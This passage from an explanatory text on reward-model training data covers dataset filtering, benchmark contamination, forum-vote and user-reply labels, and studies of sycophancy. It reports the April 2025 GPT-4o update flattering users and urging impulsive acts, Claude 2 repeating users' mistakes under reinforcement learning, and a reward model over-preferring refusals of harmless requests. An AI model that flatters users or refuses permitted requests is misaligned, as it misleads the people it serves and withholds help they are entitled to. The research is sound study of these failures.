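The reward model was also not independent enough for this comparison, because its training data included UltraFeedback. TuluDPO, the largest of the five datasets with 272,898 pairs, also contains part of UltraFeedback. Disagreements with such a reward model can still reveal scattered mistakes, as they did in Anthropic's dataset. But if GPT-4 favoured one style throughout UltraFeedback, the reward model probably learned to favour it too, and the two would agree on pairs where that preference led both to the wrong choice.

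Better evidence comes from training policies with and without the suspect pairs. Djuhera and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train two language models on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's newer, human-labelled dataset. Removing pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label raised average scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points on two collections of benchmarks. Keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps in reward-model scores lowered the benchmark averages by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The reward model was apparently right often enough when it disagreed with the label for the filtering to help, but the benefit was small, and removing close pairs may account for some of it.

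The researchers also combined the best parts of all five datasets. They first kept only well-written prompts, moderately high-scoring answers and pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO. A model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 54.2 over fourteen benchmarks when trained on these pairs, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. The researchers then added back 20,000 pairs, mostly about mathematics and code, for which they still required the reward model to agree with the label. This restored a better mix of tasks and raised the model's average to 56.0, a larger gain than all the earlier filtering had produced.

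### Pairs whose better answer is known in advance

The code dataset in the audit consists of synthetic pairs. Its maker inserted bugs into working programs to create the rejected versions, so nobody had to judge which version was better. The reward model's rankings matched these labels more often than they matched those in the other four datasets, as one would expect if the labels are right and the bugs are easy to see.

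But the working versions also contain comments explaining the code, while the buggy versions have no comments pointing out the bugs. A reward model could therefore tell many of the working and buggy versions apart by their comments, without learning to recognise bugs. Djuhera and colleagues found some pairs in which both programs did the same thing and the preferred one just had more commentary.

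Training on this dataset still raised the Llama-based model's score on one coding benchmark from 57.9 to 70.7, a larger gain than with any of the other four datasets. But its score on a test of commonsense reasoning fell from 60.4 to 53.4. Even with correct labels, 55,000 pairs about one subject can make a poor general dataset.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) trained language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages. Programs supplied the rewards for mathematics and code, and a learned reward model supplied them for general helpfulness and creative writing. NVIDIA trained this reward model on 82,000 pairs, a combination of HelpSteer data and synthetic pairs.

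To make some of the rejected answers, the researchers altered the original prompt so that it was slightly off topic, then had a model answer the altered version. If the original prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", the altered one might be "Why are sunsets red?" The resulting answer is fluent, accurate and about the same physics, but it doesn't answer the original question. Researchers call such an answer a hard negative, because a reward model can't reject it for being rude, garbled or badly formatted.

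If one model writes both answers in the same style, this kind of pair has an advantage over an AI-labelled one, because the reward model can't use length or tone to pick the better answer and has to check whether it fits the question. The label can still be wrong when the altered prompt is too close to the original. For example, an explanation of why sunsets are red may well also explain why the sky is blue.

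The stage that used the reward model came first in the sequence. Wang and colleagues report that it improved both reasoning and conversation, partly by making the model less wordy. The whole sequence, including the later stages, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena Hard score by 17.9 points, so that gain can't be credited to the reward model's data alone.

### Easy pairs and weak tests

Hard negatives are worth the effort because the Bradley–Terry loss gives little weight to pairs that a reward model already ranks confidently. One pair that the reward model scores equally has about as much influence on training as 200 pairs in which the better answer already leads by 6 points. A developer who pairs good answers with nonsense can produce a million correct labels at almost no cost, but the reward model will soon learn hardly anything from them.

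Code makes it possible to collect harder pairs with reliable labels. *CodeScaler* (February 2026) derives preference labels for programs from unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. A program that passes all the tests is preferred to one that fails. Two programs by the same model can differ in a single condition, so the pair may be hard to judge by reading, but running the tests shows within seconds which one passes.

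The accuracy of the labels depends on the tests. If 40% of a model's programs for a problem are correct and the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones, then out of 100 programs, the 40 correct ones pass, and so do 6 faulty ones. About 13% of the programs labelled correct are therefore faulty. This share grows quickly on harder problems, where fewer programs are correct.

| Share of programs that are correct | Faulty programs among those that pass, if tests catch 90% of faults | If tests catch 99% |
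|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |
| 2% | 83% | 33% |

When both programs in a pair are faulty but one passes the tests and the other fails, the label shows only which fault the tests happened to catch. On the hardest problems in the table, most pairs would be like this unless the tests were very thorough.

These errors may not average out. A test suite that doesn't include an empty list will pass programs that crash on one, whichever model wrote them. Such programs are then labelled correct throughout the dataset, so the reward model gets no training signal to score them lower. Tests can also reverse the label by rejecting correct programs, for instance when they require results in a particular order but the problem allows any order. A developer who moves to harder problems to get more informative pairs therefore also needs better tests.

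## Skywork-Reward-V2: filtering 40 million comparisons

By 2025, developers had published tens of millions of comparisons, nearly all of them with prompts or answers written by AI models. Skywork AI, part of the Chinese technology company Kunlun, gathered 40 million of these pairs from more than 40 public sources and called the collection SynPref-40M. At about 2,500 pairs a week, its annotators would have needed 300 years to check them all. Instead, they carefully checked a small share, and their labels guided language models and reward models in filtering the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) describes the method and the reward models trained on the 26 million pairs that remained.

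### High scores on one benchmark

The researchers first compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, but others fell or hardly changed. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench but averaged only 60.1 on six other benchmarks. An older model, FsfairX, scored 84.7 on RewardBench and averaged 64.6 on those six.

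Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 were built on the same Skywork reward model from 2024 or had very similar training data. The researchers concluded that open preference data and open reward models had both stagnated since September 2024.

Pooling the public datasets did not help. The researchers trained one reward model on each popular dataset and another on all of them together. The model trained on the whole pool averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly less than the 69.4 for the best single dataset. The average was 68.8 for UltraFeedback, 68.2 for HelpSteer3 and 63.6 for HelpSteer2.

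### The 80,000 pairs used as a seed

Skywork-Reward-V2 started from a small dataset that the same company had released a year earlier. For that dataset, described in *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected about 378,000 public pairs and kept 81,973. Most of the pairs they kept came from Magpie, a family of datasets built by giving chat models an empty conversation template, which the models fill with a made-up user request. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, had scored five answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. People had labelled only about 17% of the 81,973 pairs.

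ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from a small Llama model than to those from much larger ones. Liu and colleagues assumed this was a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. They then selected pairs by their average score, keeping the top 30% of mathematics and code pairs and the top 10% of other pairs.

A reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 93.8 on RewardBench after training on the selected pairs, 92.6 after training on all 378,000, and 88.1 after training on a popular mixture of 700,000. The researchers also tried seven alternatives to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and none beat it on average.

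The dataset overlapped with RewardBench. Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, described the overlap in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script looked for prompts that shared a run of at least seven words. *Skywork-Reward* reports that the script matched 5,402 prompts in the training set with 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. In Lambert's own breakdown, about 80% of the matches were in mathematics and code. He suspected that Meta had trained its Llama models on some of these prompts. If so, the largest Llama may have reproduced them when Magpie's makers used it to generate new ones.

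The overlap probably did not explain the high score. When Liu and colleagues removed the affected Magpie pairs and retrained, the 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, and a smaller model's rose from 92.5 to 93.1. The cleaned set still matched 460 benchmark prompts, but removing the matching pairs as well made almost no difference. Lambert's script compared only prompts, so a match doesn't mean the training set contained RewardBench's answers.

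A dataset can fit a benchmark too closely without sharing any text with it, though. After more filtering, the researchers raised the larger model's score to 96.3 with only 66,000 pairs. They withheld that model, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

### Eight rounds of human and AI labels

The cleaned 80,000-pair set became the seed for SynPref-40M. Over eight rounds, the researchers added human and AI labels for up to a million pairs in total.

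Language models first wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities the user would want, and how to judge that pair. Annotators corrected the notes and then chose an answer. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult models such as GPT-4o, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

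These labels are "human" in a looser sense than those in OpenAI's or NVIDIA's projects. For objective questions, a language model had often marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. This saved a lot of time, but it meant annotators could defer to the model. They worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair they couldn't decide, so the data contain relatively few judgments of taste.

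In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. They then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model found difficult. Write p for the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. The number of similar pairs to retrieve is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

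Suppose people preferred the answer about scattered light, and the reward model scores it 1.5 and the answer about the reflected sea 0.5. Then p is 0.73 and 8 × 0.27 is about 2.2, which rounds up to three, so the rule retrieves three similar pairs. If the scores were reversed, the rule would retrieve eight. For a barely correct prediction, with p at 0.51, it retrieves four, half as many as for a wrong one.

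For the earlier dataset, Liu and colleagues had done almost the opposite with difficult safety prompts, keeping only pairs that an existing reward model already ranked correctly. Including the others lowered its general accuracy by more than it improved safety. A pair that contradicts the reward model may be a useful correction or a wrong label, and relabelling lets a developer tell which.

Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each pair included up to eight similar human-verified pairs with their labels. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, with the answers in random order, and the researchers combined the verdicts first within each model and then across models.

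To test this procedure, the researchers used it to relabel human-verified pairs. Language models without human guidance matched the existing labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With guidance and similar examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The comparison favours the AI-assisted methods because the original annotators had also used AI tools. It also measures only agreement with those annotators, who may sometimes have been wrong.

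### Sorting the rest without people

About 39 million pairs remained, and nobody checked their labels by hand. If the best reward model from the eight rounds agreed with a pair's published label, the label passed the first check. If it disagreed, language models judged the pair, again with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also had to agree with the published label. (*Skywork-Reward-V2* calls this a gold reward model, but unlike the ones in simulations, it learned from people's choices.)

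Suppose a public dataset lists the answer about the sea as the better one. If the first reward model and the language models both pick the other answer, the pair goes into the discarded pool. The filter kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The researchers also trained an experimental reward model, the 40M version, on data that included discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

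The researchers asked people to judge random samples of the filter's decisions.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with the labels it kept | People agreed with the labels it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 | 72% | 61% |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
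| The last two combined | 86% | 92% |

Labels reversed using the oldest filter were correct only slightly more often than chance. The new filter was much more accurate, but if people disagree with 14% of the labels it kept, that is still about 3.6 million of the 26 million pairs. These errors should do little harm in a dataset this large if they are scattered randomly, but if they come from a preference that all the filtering models share, such as one for a certain format, every check would miss them.

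### What the filtering added

The researchers measured the effect of filtering on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. They retrained the reward model after every round on all the data so far. The table shows the model's average benchmark scores.

| How the researchers treated the data | Seed data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all published labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
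| Filtered with AI only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with AI only, reversed rejected labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, reversed rejected labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

By round 8, reversing the rejected labels had added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. This makes sense if the AI-only filter often selected the wrong labels to reverse. Reversing suspicious labels had also helped in the earlier experiment on Anthropic's comparisons.

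Most of the data came after the eight rounds. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the seed data, but with filtering, this stage brought the largest gains. More data therefore helped only once the labels were good enough.

In a preliminary run, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on just 1.8% of the 16 million filtered pairs, or about 290,000 comparisons. Labelling any 290,000 pairs would not produce the same result, because the filter that selected these depended on months of human checking.

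In the first round, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Another experiment varied the resources available to annotators.

| Information and tools | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seed reward model, before new labels | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
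| They also saw the notes on each pair | 72.1 |
| They also used search engines and language models, under the full instructions | 74.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different batch of pairs in each condition. Before this labelling, reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may be noise. Most of the improvement came when annotators could look things up and run code. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking answers thoroughly than for human labelling itself.

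The researchers did not repeat the full process with each part removed, because every round builds on the previous ones and takes a long time. The poor results for AI-only filtering may also be out of date. Late in the project, they added stronger language models, some of which could search the web. All the judges they had used, voting together, averaged 86.0 over seven benchmarks, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The strongest reasoning models might need less human guidance, but cost and access limits had kept the researchers from using them for automatic filtering at scale.

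### Small models ahead of large ones

All the new reward models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The table compares some of them with earlier models, and its last column is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
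| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which is about forty times as large. The smaller model did better on five benchmarks but worse on both versions of RewardBench, so the ranking depends on which benchmarks are averaged.

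Comparing the two models based on Llama 3.1 8B shows the effect of the data more clearly, because both started from the same language model. Training on the 26 million pairs instead of the cleaned 80,000-pair set raised the average from 69.1 to 85.8. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%. Shared biases in the filter had evidently not made the reward model favour style over substance, at least on this benchmark.

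### Removing five letters

The scores were so much higher than earlier ones that Zhilin Wang, an expert outside the company and the first author of HelpSteer2, doubted them and tested the models himself. Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that Skywork had not released the new data and had no plans to, so anyone looking for overlap with the benchmarks had to test the reward models indirectly.

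JudgeBench contains 154 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge whose prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, for example as KKKKK. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. This doesn't change which answer is correct, so a reward model that judges the content should score about the same.

| Reward model | Original questions | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
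|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |

The 40M version lost 21 of the 154 questions, while the version without the recycled pairs lost seven. This erased the 40M version's advantage, which suggests that some of the recycled pairs had taught it the benchmark's format. Wang considers leaked benchmark data a possible but unproven cause. The test is small, and Wang works on competing reward models.

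Wang's results are less damaging for the main 26-million-pair version. Its score dropped about as much as those of the older models, and at 70.1 it was still 16 points ahead of the 2024 model with the same base. Wang also suspects that Llama's own training data included some of the benchmark material, because Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher than the newer Qwen3 8B after training on the same pairs.

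Skywork's researchers removed every pair that shared a run of thirteen words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for shorter runs in the answers as well and had a language model review the matches, none of which proved to be real overlap. But such searches can miss a reworded question, or one with its multiple-choice options in a different order.

*RewardBench 2* is a useful check because it came out only in June 2025 and uses new prompts written by people. On this benchmark, the reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 points higher than its 2024 predecessor, compared with a 28-point gain on the older RM-Bench. The 12-point gain is still substantial, but the difference could mean that the older scores are inflated or that the new benchmark is harder.

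### From scores to trained policies

Wang also objected that the July paper had not used the reward models to train any policies. A later version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports training two language models with each of four reward models. The last two columns show the policies' average scores on four benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
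|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 2024, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 2024, 27 billion parameters | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, 4 billion parameters | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, 8 billion parameters | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Ranking the reward models by their average score on seven benchmarks correctly predicted the order of the policies both times. Ranking them by RewardBench alone did not, because the 27-billion-parameter model scored higher there than the 4-billion-parameter model, which produced better policies. This supports the researchers' case for testing reward models on many benchmarks. The best policies also scored slightly higher than the official chat versions of the same language models, which scored 40.2 and 51.2.

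This evidence comes from only four reward models, however, and AI judges scored the policies' answers on these benchmarks. The training prompts also came from Skywork's pool of preference data, which may have favoured the new reward models over the older ones. People judged answers only in a separate test of the reward models, on comparisons that Skywork had kept out of training. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the human judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed only 71.0% of the time, despite its high benchmark average.

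### What the human labels cost

The paper's figures allow a wide range of estimates for the amount of human work. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced between 2,000 and 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Elsewhere, the researchers say only that there were "fewer than 500K" human-verified pairs. They estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so 100,000 labels would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000, and 500,000 would have cost up to $350,000.

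Even $0.70 is far below the $18 per comparison in Lambert's estimate for Llama 2. Meta's annotators had to write prompts and hold conversations, while Skywork's judged existing pairs with help from AI. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay. A developer who wants comparisons of its own policy's answers can't get them from public datasets.

The researchers suggest how another team might spend $50,000, but at their assumed prices the plan would cost about $80,000. They allot $25,000 to 50,000 human labels, and the rest to 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each and automatic filtering of several million pairs at $0.01 each. The AI labels alone would use up the second $25,000, and filtering three million pairs would cost another $30,000. Human labels would then account for less than a third of the total cost.

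## WorldPM and GPT-4o: learning from users' votes and ratings

Even at Skywork's prices, a developer has to find and pay annotators. Ordinary users judge answers for free whenever they vote on a forum reply, click a thumbs-up, or tell a chatbot that it made a mistake. This is by far the most plentiful human feedback. According to OpenAI's April 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 labels a week, about 200 times as many as Skywork's annotators produced.

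Developers also have the least control over this feedback. Nobody trains the users or checks their work, and they choose which answers to rate. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, friendly, or what the user hoped to hear. But users know what they wanted, whereas annotators often have to guess why a stranger made a request.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how good a reward model can become by learning from forum votes alone. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, treated each forum post as a prompt, picked two replies at random, and labeled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the preferred answer.

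They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The table shows its accuracy on four tests.

| Source of the votes | People's choices in a chatbot arena | Questions with a known answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
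| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |

With the same number of pairs, Stack Exchange did better than the other two sites on every test. Votes on mathematics alone worked about as well as votes from the whole site, even for predicting which everyday answers people like. Stack Exchange may have done better because its users vote on whether an answer solves a problem, and many of them can try the answer before voting. The weak result for Reddit fits Ivison and colleagues' experiment, in which half a million pairs based on Reddit votes hardly improved a policy.

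The researchers then gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, over ten times as many as Meta bought for Llama 2. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets throughout training.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Reject a well-written answer that is off topic, incomplete or contains a planted error | Loss fell steadily at all three model sizes |
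| Objective (6 sets) | Pick the correct answer to a question about mathematics, code or science, or the one that follows precise instructions | Loss fell on all six sets for the largest model and on none for the smallest |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Predict the choices of arena users, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose at all three sizes |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage. On the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two sets but got worse on harder ones, such as graduate-level science questions. More votes therefore helped only when the model was large enough to learn what made the better answers correct.

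### Why the subjective tests did not improve

Wang and colleagues think that the subjective tests partly reward a style that the model gradually stops favouring. Early in training, the model relied on length even more than the voters did. It was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, its accuracy stayed about the same on pairs won by the longer answer but kept rising on pairs won by the shorter one. To rank the latter correctly, the model had to learn something about the content of the answers.

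A reward model that loses a preference for long, heavily formatted answers will seem to get worse on a test whose labels favour them. To check for this, the researchers measured the length of each answer and counted its lists, headings and bold phrases. They then adjusted the test for differences between the two answers in these features. The adjustment greatly changed the results on arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and its effect grew with training. With the adjustment, the largest model also did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on arena votes.

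Style can't be the whole explanation. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, whose annotators were closely supervised, yet more votes didn't improve the model's predictions there either. Even on the other two sets, the adjusted results improved with larger models but not with more data, which the researchers call an open question. Differences in taste may explain some of it. When two answers are equally good and readers are split, votes from Stack Exchange can't show which one a particular group of annotators will choose.

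The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, and two AI-judged benchmarks showed different results for the same training run. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, the largest model kept improving until it had seen about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is only asked to choose the better answer, it peaked at 600,000 pairs.

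Forum votes were most useful as preparation for training on more careful labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without training it on the votes first. OffsetBias tests whether a reward model rejects answers that are well written but wrong. For Arena Hard, the reward model picked the best of 64 answers.

| Later training data | OffsetBias without votes | OffsetBias with votes | Arena Hard without votes | Arena Hard with votes |
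|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 78.9 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 81.7 | 82.9 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| RLHFlow mixture, 800,000 pairs | 83.4 | 85.7 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

On OffsetBias, training on the votes and then on 7,000 carefully labeled pairs gave a better result than training on 800,000 pairs without the votes. This was not true on Arena Hard, and with the largest model and the largest dataset, training on the votes first sometimes made the reward model slightly worse. Still, cheap votes and a small, carefully labeled dataset seem to work well together, since the model learns general features of good answers from the votes and the careful labels then adjust its preferences.

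### Labels from what users write next

Chatbot users also leave feedback in their next message. If the user replies "No, that's the wrong city", the previous answer was probably bad. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built a training set from such replies in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% criticised it, and 1% praised it. The researchers used an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort replies into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement (such as a relevant follow-up question) and explicit satisfaction. When the evidence was weak, it had to label the reply neutral.

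Peng and colleagues then counted a neutral reply as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and was on a similar topic, which added about 12,000 examples. They also changed 572 labels where users had complained because the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. After dropping the remaining neutral replies, they had 186,000 answers, each with a grade from 1 to 4.

Because each grade applies to a single answer, the researchers didn't use the Bradley–Terry loss. Their reward model estimates the chances that an answer deserves a grade above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these chances. If the chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores are on a common scale across prompts.

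The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7 on the hard, style-based part of RM-Bench, compared with 49.3 for Skywork's 2024 model of the same size. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about answers that are long but wrong, so a reward model trained on users' replies learns not to treat length as a sign of quality. But they compared their model mostly with older ones. Skywork-Reward-V2's model, built on the same Qwen3 8B base, scored more than seven points higher on both RewardBench and JudgeBench.

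The 572 corrected labels made up only 0.3% of the data but had a large effect. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter version, accuracy on requests that a chatbot should refuse was 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. The dataset may have contained so few refusals that these labels largely determined what the model learned about them. But the corrections also made the reward model prefer refusals too often, lowering its accuracy on harmless requests, where the chatbot should help, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

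When the amount of data stayed the same, datasets with ten times as many users consistently gave better reward models, as one would expect if each person's quirks are partly independent. Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to choose between answers that a Llama model generated during DPO training, which raised the Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Using the older ArmoRM instead raised it to 60.4.

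The filtering doesn't deal with users who are sure of something false. If a chatbot explains that air scatters blue light and the user replies "No, it's because of the sea", the reply looks like a correction, so the true answer gets a low grade. The researchers checked for unjustified complaints about refusals but not about facts, and they did not test whether their reward model favours answers that agree with the user.

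### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw how serious this can be when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. A week after the release, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer follow-up to its first post. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

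The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

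In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first post, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

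Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and that each of three changes adds 0.4 to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

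OpenAI has not published a test in which it removed only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown. The reasons to suspect them are the timing and a plausible mechanism. Memory is also a plausible cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a description of the user placed directly before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, without further training.

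Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

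The user trial was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on the ratings produces more flattery, and a trial that counts the same ratings shows an improvement. Only the expert testers had the job of judging the answers by some other standard.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop one, even when user trials look good. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

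### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Eighteen months earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had looked in preference data for the origin of sycophancy (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the annotator's choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

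With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer annotators chose. Annotators were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest.

The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with a full explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately tough, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeing answer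 from 4,096 candidates. Crowdworkers without internet access also had more trouble recognising the truth when the misconceptions were more difficult.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so human preferences can't be its only source.

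Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases agreement. They consider prompts where the user believes something false and each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. Weak optimisation makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the corrections, and less common if lower.

A simplified version of their formula shows how much a small preference can grow. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer agreement, all agreeing answers get the same score, and so do all corrections. The Bradley–Terry gap between them is log(0.6/0.4). If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, then

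new odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^β

where β is the strength of optimisation, or 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty. A policy that agrees 20% of the time has odds of 0.25 to start with.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | How often the policy agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

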